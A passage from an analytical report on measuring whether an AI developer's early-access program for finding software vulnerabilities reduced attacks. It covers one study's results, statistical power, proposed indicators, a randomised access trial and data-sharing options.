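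Results from June onward are harder to interpret because Anthropic enlarged Glasswing that month, upgraded some partners to Mythos 5 and released Fable 5. Fable 5 was on public sale throughout the second half of Mosk's post-launch period, though it passed cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Only the April and May results come close to measuring the original program alone, and the estimated effect is smallest in those months.

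Another problem is that Anthropic picked partners whose software much of the world depends on, and these companies had the most reason to search harder for flaws as AI improved, with or without early access. Difference-in-differences corrects for Microsoft always publishing more flaws than a router maker, but not for the possibility that Microsoft was about to expand its search anyway.

### How good a comparison are the Chinese firms?

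The Chinese firms are much smaller. Even the 27 that Mosk names average five flaws a month each, compared with 29 for each Glasswing firm. Using only those 27 lowers the estimated effect to about 90%. Five companies account for about two-thirds of the Chinese flaws, and the top two, Tenda and TOTOLINK, make routers.

The two groups' flaws also become public in different ways. Before the launch, hardly any of the Chinese firms' flaws were credited to the firms' own staff. Outsiders found most of them, and VulDB, an independent database, issued 44% of the CVE identifiers. So the Chinese figures mainly reflect how much attention outside researchers paid to Chinese products, and can't show whether security teams without Mythos Preview also started finding more flaws in their own code.

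Since 2021, China has required makers to report flaws to the government within two days and barred researchers from publishing details before a fix exists. If the authorities had tightened these rules in spring 2026, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and Glasswing would have looked more effective than it was. Mosk finds no sign that they did. Chinese makers themselves published 62 flaws a month after the launch, compared with 46 before, and more outside researchers got credit for flaws in Chinese products. He can't rule out that the government withheld flaws that never reached a public database.

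A more concrete concern is that VulDB issued 172 identifiers for Chinese products in April but only 85, 34 and 18 in the next three months, before recovering in August. This made the Chinese firms fall behind for a reason unrelated to their software, and probably exaggerates the effect for May to July. The distortion should be small over the full six months, because VulDB's monthly average in that period was slightly higher than before the launch.

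One or two unusual companies don't seem to have produced the whole result, although with only 13 treated firms they could have. When Mosk left out each Glasswing firm in turn, the estimate stayed between about 100% and 140%, and most statistical methods designed for small groups confirmed the increase. The increase in disclosures is therefore well established, but its size and how much of it Mythos Preview caused remain uncertain.

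### Did fixing slow down?

If repairs were a bottleneck, firms that suddenly found more flaws should have taken longer to fix each one. Mosk tested this with flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys flaws from researchers, reports them to the makers of the affected products, and records the dates of each report and fix. Glasswing firms became about 28% faster at fixing flaws relative to other makers, although this could be due to chance. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

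He also looked at how long Linux distributors then took to pass fixes on to their users. The median time for flaws in Glasswing firms' products stayed at one day.

Both tests cover only flaws that makers had fixed and disclosed by the time Mosk collected the data, so they have the same weakness as Anthropic's "two weeks to patch". The 13 firms together made about 470 extra disclosures a month, or 2,800 in six months, while Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Companies may have fixed some of the others on their own servers without publishing anything, and some of the findings came from partners outside the study, but a large share could still be waiting for repair. The backlog could be growing even if published fixes show no slowdown, as it is at the open-source projects that Anthropic's dashboard tracks.

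### Outside researchers looked elsewhere

Many independent researchers earn money by finding flaws in large companies' products. Once those companies had Mythos Preview, the researchers were competing with it. Mosk followed 7,237 outsiders who had received credit for at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China, compared with those who had never worked on Glasswing firms' code. They were as likely as before to report at least one flaw in a given month.

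(The tripling of outside reports to Glasswing firms came mostly from newcomers, so it doesn't contradict this result.)

These percentages are based on small numbers. For researchers who had worked mainly on Glasswing firms' code, the decline is about one flaw every two years. Some of that decline may have begun earlier, since these researchers' reports to Glasswing firms were already falling slowly in 2025.

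If the shift is real, it is a spillover like those from Y2K repairs. It would raise disclosures at firms without access and so make the program's effect look smaller than it was.

### A lower share of exploited flaws

More disclosures could have given attackers more to work with. Mosk therefore looked at the share of each group's newly published flaws that had appeared in CISA's or VulnCheck's records of real attacks within a fixed time:

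| Share of Glasswing firms' flaws exploited | Change compared with Chinese firms | Change compared with 26 large firms outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Within a month of publication | down 0.9 points from 1.4% | down 0.6 points from 1.6% (not significant) |
| Within three months | down 0.8 points from 1.7% (not significant) | down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| By the day of publication (zero-day) | down 0.8 points from 1.2% | down 0.9 points from 1.4% |

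All six estimates point in the same direction, but the one-month result is significant only against the Chinese firms and the three-month result only against the other comparison firms, which suggests the measurement is noisy. The Chinese comparison rests on especially few cases, since attackers exploited only eight of those firms' flaws within three months in the period studied, compared with 59 of the Glasswing firms' flaws.

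A falling share doesn't have to mean fewer attacks. Before access, the 13 Glasswing firms published about 377 flaws a month, and attackers used about 6.5 of them within three months:

6.5 ÷ 377 = 1.7%

Suppose the firms then publish 120% more flaws, or about 830 a month, and attackers still use 6.5:

6.5 ÷ 830 = 0.8%

The share of flaws that attackers exploit has fallen by more than half, but they have used exactly as many flaws as before, and the program hasn't prevented any attacks. This effect is called dilution. Mosk concludes that it explains his result, since the number of exploited flaws stayed at about 6.5 a month.

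Companies often learn of a zero-day flaw because they catch somebody using it. Flaws that a model finds by reading code are not discovered this way, so adding thousands of them almost automatically dilutes the zero-day share, even if attackers carry on as before.

The flaws added after the launch had about the same predicted chance of exploitation (EPSS score) as earlier flaws. The number with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers therefore had more ready-made exploit code, but recorded attacks didn't increase in the first three months. Mosk suggests that attackers can handle only so many flaws and choose the most profitable. If so, the limit may not last, because AI can do much of the attackers' work. The comparison with firms outside China used three-month windows that had all closed by the end of August, just as GLM-5.3's weights came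 out, so it doesn't cover the attacks of that autumn.

### Too few attacks to measure a change

Finding no change in the number of exploited flaws is different from showing that there was none. These ranges, calculated from Mosk's standard errors, compare the Glasswing firms with the 26 large firms outside China:

| Number of exploited flaws | Best estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
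| Within one month | 11% more | 54% fewer to 164% more |
| Within three months | 34% fewer | 68% fewer to 38% more |
| Zero-day | 29% fewer | 73% fewer to 84% more |
| N-day, within three months | 20% fewer | 78% fewer to 191% more |

Mosk's claim that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks holds for the three-month total and for zero-days, but not for N-day exploitation, the kind that publishing more flaws would be expected to cause. The data are compatible with Glasswing having reduced exploitation at these firms by two-thirds, and nearly compatible with its having increased exploitation by 40%.

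The difficulty is statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect of a given size. Attackers exploit about four zero-day flaws a month in the Glasswing firms' products, so about 24 would be expected in six months. Counts of rare, independent events typically vary by roughly the square root of the expected count, which here is 4.9. About 95% of the time, chance alone would leave the count within 1.96 × 4.9 = 9.6 of the expected 24. The count would have to fall below about 14, a drop of 40%, to be distinguishable from chance.

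If Glasswing prevented a quarter of these attacks, the expected count would fall from 24 to 18. That would be a considerable success, but a six-month study would detect it only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 29 months, and by then nearly everyone would have a comparable model. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that we know exactly how many attacks to expect without the program. Mosk's comparison with firms outside China covers only flaws published in the first two months after the launch, or about eight zero-days, so the count would have had to fall by about 70% for the comparison to detect it reliably.

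Any benefit may also take time to appear. Attackers had probably developed many of the zero-day exploits they used in spring and summer before the launch. If defenders found flaws first, the number of zero-days would fall only as attackers used up those exploits and failed to replace them.

In the body of the paper, Mosk calls the fall in the exploited share "suggestive rather than established". The abstract more strongly concludes that frontier AI helped defenders "find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them", which a reader could easily take to mean that the program reduced attacks. Mosk also writes that attackers weren't using the added flaws. The claim that defenders found them first depends on that fact but isn't proved by it, because attackers might never have found those flaws.

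In the abstract, "fix" also refers only to what the makers released. Mosk has no data on when users installed the fixes, so his results describe the latest versions of these firms' software, which many customers were not yet running.

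## Which indicators and study designs would answer the question?

Public records don't show when users install a fix, but companies could share the data they already have on this. Attackers also exploit too few flaws for a short study like Mosk's to detect even a large drop in exploitation. This problem is harder to deal with, and researchers would need to measure how easily attackers could get in instead of waiting for them to try.

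### Ten indicators

Each measure in this table covers one step between finding a flaw and preventing harm. The last column lists published work that used or proposed a similar measure, and "new" marks measures proposed here.

| Indicator | Data, and who holds it | Success | Failure | How it could be gamed | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed flaws, by severity | Review records; AI developer and software makers | Many serious flaws that attackers could reach | Mostly minor flaws, as at curl | Inflate severity; count one flaw several times | Anthropic |
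| Share fixed at 30 and 90 days, counting open cases | Dates of reports and fixes; developer and makers | Most serious flaws fixed by day 90, with fixes that withstand new attacks | Many serious flaws still open | Report only easy flaws; search less | Sistany, adapted |
| Share of machines updated | Internet scans and update servers; makers and scanning companies | Most exposed machines updated before attacks start | Attacks start first | Count only well-run customers | Durumeric and colleagues |
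| Rediscovery | Duplicate reports, with dates and tools; makers | Others find many of the same flaws, but after the fix | Others find them before the fix, or never | Count the developer's own repeats | Herr and colleagues |
| Number of zero-day attacks | Attack catalogues and investigations; CISA, VulnCheck, security firms | Falls relative to similar firms | Stays level or rises relative to them | Look less hard for intruders | Mosk |
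| Time from disclosure to first attack | Same sources | Longer than installation takes | Shorter than installation takes | Start the clock late | VulnCheck |
| Unauthorised access | Access logs; developer | Few cases, which the developer catches within hours | Outsiders discover them first | Define "access" narrowly | New |
| Capability lag | Tests of rival models; AISI, CAISI, Epoch AI | Longer than repair and installation | Shorter than repair and installation | Pick tests that rivals fail | AISI |
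| Maintainers' workload | Hours worked and reports waiting; maintainers | Fewer hours per useful fix | Backlog grows or volunteers quit | Leave out unpaid hours | New |
| Attacks and losses at organisations left out | Incident reports and claims; regulators and insurers | Fall as fixes spread | Rise as attackers change targets | Leave out small organisations | New |

The people who rate a vulnerability's severity should work for neither the AI developer nor the company whose software has the flaw, and they shouldn't know which model found it. Open Source Security's *vulnerability economics* (2026) points out that companies have a financial reason to call a reported vulnerability an ordinary bug or to lower its rating. An AI developer has the opposite incentive, because serious flaws make its model look more useful.

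Companies can easily manipulate their fix rates without lying. Sistany counts a flaw as identified once somebody has confirmed it and removed duplicates, and as fixed only when it is gone from the product, so blocking an attack in some other way doesn't count. A company can still raise its rate by searching less. Suppose it finds 100 flaws and fixes 60, then stops scanning its oldest code, finds 70 and fixes 50. Its rate has risen from 60% to 71%, although it has fixed ten fewer flaws. Sistany therefore wants companies to publish what they scanned, and with which settings, next to every fix rate.

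Evaluators should measure the time to first attack from when outsiders can first see the corrected code. Some makers release a fix without announcing it, and Jericho notes that attackers study patches to find these fixes. Measuring from the later announcement would make attackers look faster than they were.

Commey recommends estimating the capability lag separately for each group of people. A single average would not show whether restricting access had delayed attackers or mainly other defenders.

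### How much of a good record is luck?

A fix can arrive before an attack because the maker was quick, or because no attacker had got round to the flaw. Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, propose a way to tell how far a disclosure record exceeds chance. Their model follows six events:

- the maker learns of the flaw
- the maker has a fix ready
- users install the fix
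- the public learns of the flaw
- an exploit becomes public
- somebody observes an attack

Six events can come in 720 orders, but a maker can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, and users can't install a fix that doesn't exist, which leaves 120. The model also assumes that publishing an exploit immediately tells the public about the flaw, and that a maker learns of a flaw before the public does or immediately after. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* (coordinated vulnerability disclosure) lists the 70 orders that remain. They range from the worst, where attacks come first and the fix comes last, to the best, where users install the fix before the public learns of the flaw, anyone publishes an exploit, or attacks begin.

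CERT/CC's *A Random Walk through CVD States* explains that nobody can observe disclosure without any skill, because even the first people to practice it had some. The model therefore calculates what luck alone would produce by treating every event that could happen next as equally likely. On that assumption, the worst order of events would occur in 8.3% of cases and the best in 0.26%.

A small version with attacks left out shows how the calculation works. At the start, three things can happen: the maker learns of the flaw, the public learns of it, or somebody publishes an exploit. Two of the three make the flaw public, so the maker has a one-in-three chance of learning first. It then has a one-in-three chance of finishing the fix before the flaw becomes public, and users have a one-in-three chance of installing the fix before then. Only four orders are possible:

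| Order | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Public, maker, fix, installation | 2/3 | 66.7% |
| Maker, public, fix, installation | 1/3 × 2/3 | 22.2% |
| Maker, fix, public, installation | 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 | 7.4% |
| Maker, fix, installation, public | 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 | 3.7% |

In the last two orders, the fix is ready before the flaw becomes public, so this happens by chance in 11.1% of cases. The full model gives the same figure.

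CERT/CC's *Benchmarking CVD* turns the comparison into a score:

skill = (observed share − chance share) ÷ (1 − chance share)

A score of 0 means no better than luck, and 1 means that the good order always occurred. CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* applies the method to 2,694 flaws that Microsoft patched between March 2017 and May 2020, and to 73,474 public flaws from many makers:

| Good order | By chance | Observed | Score |
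|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft had a fix before the flaw was public | 11.1% | 96.9% | 0.965 |
| Microsoft had a fix before any known attack | 37.5% | 98.6% | 0.977 |
| The public knew of the flaw before an exploit was public | 50% | 98.4% | 0.968 |

(For Microsoft, CERT/CC gives overall scores of 0.969 and 0.986, but those are the observed shares. The formula gives the slightly lower scores in the table.)

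These scores overstate defenders' performance because the model has attackers eventually using every flaw, while in practice they never use most of them. If attackers use only 1% of flaws, at least 99% meet the goal of "no attack before the fix", however slow makers are. CERT/CC acknowledges that the events may not be equally likely and suggests comparing teams with one another instead of with chance.

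Counting only flaws that attackers used gives a more realistic score. Of the 495 such flaws in VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, 379 (77%) had no known attack by the day their CVE entry appeared. If each fix came out with the entry, the score is (0.77 − 0.375) ÷ 0.625, or about 0.63, which is still better than luck but well below 0.977.

The full score also rises when more unexploited flaws are counted, even if the number of exploited flaws stays the same. Mosk estimates that the zero-day share at Glasswing firms fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms, from 1.2% to about 0.4%, but he found no clear change in the number of exploited flaws. That fall in the share would raise the score from 0.981 to 0.994. An evaluation of early access should therefore apply the score only to exploited flaws, and compare firms with and without access.

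Even then, the score treats installation as a single event. CERT/CC acknowledges that machines receive a fix at different times, so an evaluator would need the dates on which 50% and 90% of machines had it. For a flaw that affects several makers, CERT/CC's *Measuring and Benchmarking MPCVD* calls for a high median score and little variation between makers. Measuring both would show whether a program served large partners well but left small ones behind.

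### A lottery for early access

Anthropic picked its partners, so any comparison between them and other firms is open to doubt. A lottery among equally eligible organisations would remove this problem, as random assignment did in the experiment with Heartbleed warning emails. More organisations wanted access to Mythos Preview than received it, so some had to wait regardless of how partners were chosen.

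A trial could run like this:

1. The developer immediately admits the few makers whose software nearly everyone uses. They stay out of the trial.
2. It screens the other applicants for security and sorts those that pass by sector, size and past number of flaws.
3. Within each category, an outside body draws lots. A third of the applicants get the restricted model with credits, a third get the same credits for public models, and a third wait.
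4. After three months, testers who don't know which group an organisation belongs to try to break into it, with its permission, using the best model that attackers can download.
5. The waiting organisations then get access, and the evaluators publish the results for all three groups.

The group with public models has the same budget as the group with the restricted model, so spending can't explain a difference in their results. Testers try to break into every organisation because real attacks are too rare to rely on.

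The size of the trial determines what it can detect. Suppose 40% of waiting organisations withstand the test, compared with 65% of those with early access. A trial with about 60 organisations in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Three groups would need about 180 in total, slightly fewer than Glasswing had in June. Detecting an effect on real break-ins would take far more organisations. If 10% suffer a serious break-in within six months and the program prevents a quarter of these, each group would need about 2,000 members, a number that only a program as large as OpenAI's could come close to.

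Fixes that spread to the waiting group would make the program look less effective than it is. To measure this, the organisers could admit 80% of applicants in some randomly chosen sectors and 20% in others, then compare the organisations still waiting. If those in the 80% sectors suffer fewer attacks, they are probably benefiting from fixes made by admitted organisations in their sector. If they suffer more, attackers have probably shifted to them. With only a dozen or so sectors, the estimate would be imprecise.

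Companies already experiment with access to AI tools. Mosk cites three field experiments with nearly 5,000 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer, in which an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about a quarter. Delaying a security tool is more serious than delaying a coding assistant, because a waiting hospital could suffer an attack that the tool would have prevented. The trial should therefore delay only access to the model. Anyone who finds a flaw in a waiting organisation's systems should still report it at once, and the organisers should end the wait early if attackers get a comparable model.

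If early access to a new model can't be assigned by lottery, an easier option is to compare how makers with and without access patch a flaw that affects many products. Light Blue Touchpaper, a security research blog, describes how the disclosure of one such flaw showed who patched quickly, reluctantly or not at all. Large makers would still have more staff, which could affect the comparison even though everyone is repairing the same flaw.

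### Deciding in advance what failure means

Almost any result can look like success if the developer chooses the measure after seeing the results. It could cite many discovered flaws as evidence that the model is powerful, or few as evidence that the software was already safe. Before anyone gets access, the developer should publish its main measures, comparison group and end date, along with the results that would count as failure. If part of the plan has to stay secret, the developer can publish a hash of that part and reveal the text later.

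These thresholds are only examples:

| Measure | Result that counts as failure | What the developer then does |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws fixed 90 days after the report | Under 50% | Pays for repairs before sending more minor reports |
| Unauthorised access | Takes more than 48 hours to notice | Admits nobody new until it has improved monitoring |
| Reports waiting at open-source projects | Double in three months | Limits reports to what each project can handle |
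| Break-in tests | Early-access group does no better than the group with public models | Spends the money on public models |

If the reports are accurate, Glasswing would have exceeded the limit on unauthorised access, because the people who used Mythos Preview without permission still had access two weeks later.

Whether it would have failed the backlog limit depends on how the open-source backlog grew between May and November, when it roughly tripled. If the backlog grew by the same number of reports each day, it doubled in about 83 days, which fails the limit. If it grew by a constant percentage, it doubled in about 104 days, which narrowly passes. To avoid this doubt, the developer should also decide in advance on which dates to count the backlog.

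### Testing old and fixed software with a later model

The least certain factor in the formula for attacks prevented is the chance that attackers would have found a flaw. Once attackers have a comparable model, evaluators can estimate that chance by running that model themselves.

They would take the version of a program from just before defenders got access and the version from the end of the head start. The model would search both, with the same budget and no hints, and people would confirm what it found. Software from makers without early access would go through the same process, because makers also remove flaws in the ordinary course of their work. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

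| | Maker with early access | Maker without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable flaws the model finds in the old version | 40 | 40 |
| Of these, still in the new version | 18 | 34 |
| Flaws in code added since | 6 | 6 |

The maker with early access removed 22 of the 40 flaws, and the other maker removed six. Early access therefore removed about 16 more flaws that an attacker with this model could have found, or 40% of the total.

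A model may recognise an old flaw because it saw the public notice or the fix during training, which would make the program look too successful. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* by including still-unpatched flaws that they had reported privately. Evaluators could likewise use flaws whose fixes the makers haven't announced, or a model whose training ended before the announcements. They should also repeat each search several times, since one run can miss a flaw that the next one finds.

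The tests must be able to detect a bad repair. Heldt and colleagues check theirs on four versions of a program: the original, a reference repair, the submitted patch and a version that doesn't work. A sound security test distinguishes the vulnerable original from the reference repair, and a sound functionality test rejects the broken version. Without the second check, a patch could pass by switching off the feature that contained the flaw. Evaluators should then show the model the patch and ask it to find a way around it, as a real attacker would.

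Searching two versions of 50 programs ten times each would cost $1 million in computing at $1,000 a run, which is what Ament and colleagues paid for each Firefox attack. That is 1% of the credits that Anthropic committed to Glasswing. Finding unknown flaws may cost more than exploiting a flaw whose fix is known, and people would still have to check the results.

### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

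Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many flaws remain in a program. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ flaws, and m flaws appear in both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose one team finds 120 flaws, another finds 80, and 30 flaws appear in both sets. The estimated total is 120 × 80 ÷ 30 = 320 flaws. Together the teams have found 120 + 80 − 30 = 170 different flaws, so about 150 remain. Even in this simple case the 95% range is wide, from roughly 70 to 220 remaining flaws.

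The method badly underestimates the number of flaws if both searches tend to find the same easy ones, as two AI models probably would. If a program has 1,000 flaws, suppose each search has a 50% chance of finding each of the 300 easy ones and a 2% chance of finding each of the 700 hard ones. Each search would find about 164 flaws, and about 75 would appear in both, giving an estimated total of 357. The two searches would have found about 253 different flaws, so the evaluators would think that about 100 remained when there were nearly 750.

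Using very different methods, such as an AI model, a fuzzer and a team of people, reduces this error but doesn't remove it, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum. It is most useful for comparing the same program before and after the head start, using the same methods both times.

Attackers' discoveries can serve as one of the searches. Whenever investigators catch someone using a flaw, or trying to, they could ask the AI developer whether it was already on its private list. If six of 24 such flaws were on the list, defenders had found about 25% of the flaws that attackers wanted, with a 95% range of about 10% to 47%. The count must include failed attempts on patched machines, because successful fixes would otherwise leave no trace. A flaw that was on the list but still unfixed would point to slow repair or a leak. This check mostly requires searching existing records, and the hashes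 Anthropic publishes would let outsiders confirm that it hadn't added entries afterwards.

### Independent access to the data

Outsiders can't calculate most of the ten indicators today. Even finding out who discovered a flaw takes a lot of work. The official CVE record lists a finder for fewer than half of its entries, and Mosk reached 73% only by combining it with advisories from 17 vendors and several other sources. Herr and colleagues could measure rediscovery in 2017 only because companies and projects cooperated. They thank staff at Google, Mozilla, OpenSSL and Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounty programs.

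One possible source is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the US government launched on 14 July 2026. According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-powered vulnerability coordination and remediation platform takes flight*, its tasks include preventing duplicate scans, confirming flaws, and prioritizing repairs and the distribution of patches. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in flaws from different industries. If several AI companies send their findings there, Gold Eagle could measure how often different models find the same flaw, which no single company can do.

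Gold Eagle has serious limits as a source of evidence. Mondaq's *New AI executive order addresses frontier models and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* explains that companies take part voluntarily, so the findings won't be a representative sample. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the program mainly coordinates repairs and doesn't order them, and that the administration hadn't specified which agency would run it or how it would protect sensitive data. Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organisations decide what to patch first.

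The government also has a conflict of interest, because it keeps some flaws secret for its own offensive operations. *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) argues that AI is discovering so many flaws that the process for deciding which flaws to keep secret must change. Makers may hesitate to give a list of unfixed flaws to a government that could use them, so it would be better for a body without an offensive role to hold the full data.

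Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours, and a fuller notification within 72 hours, when attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products, including products already on the market. These reports could date zero-day attacks much better than public catalogues do, if the authorities let researchers use them. But reporting began five months after Glasswing's launch, so it can't provide a pre-launch baseline.

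They also can't show how many known flaws a maker has left unfixed. Sistany points out that a maker who finds a flaw and decides not to fix it doesn't have to report it until somebody exploits it, and the Act's repair duties don't apply until 11 December 2027. He argues that regulators need an independent record of what a company knows to enforce a duty that depends on that knowledge.

An independent evaluator could keep such a record for a staged deployment. The evaluator would need the date of every report and fix, the names of all participants, the logs of unauthorised access, and makers' counts of updated machines. It should also have the right to publish its results even if the developer objects.

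A central copy of all this data would attract thieves. The evaluator can avoid creating one by running its calculations on the companies' own computers and taking away only totals. It could publish the totals immediately, withhold the details of each flaw until users have had time to install the fix, and name participants after the head start ends. If Anthropic had named its later partners to even one trusted researcher, Mosk's comparison with firms outside China could have continued past May.
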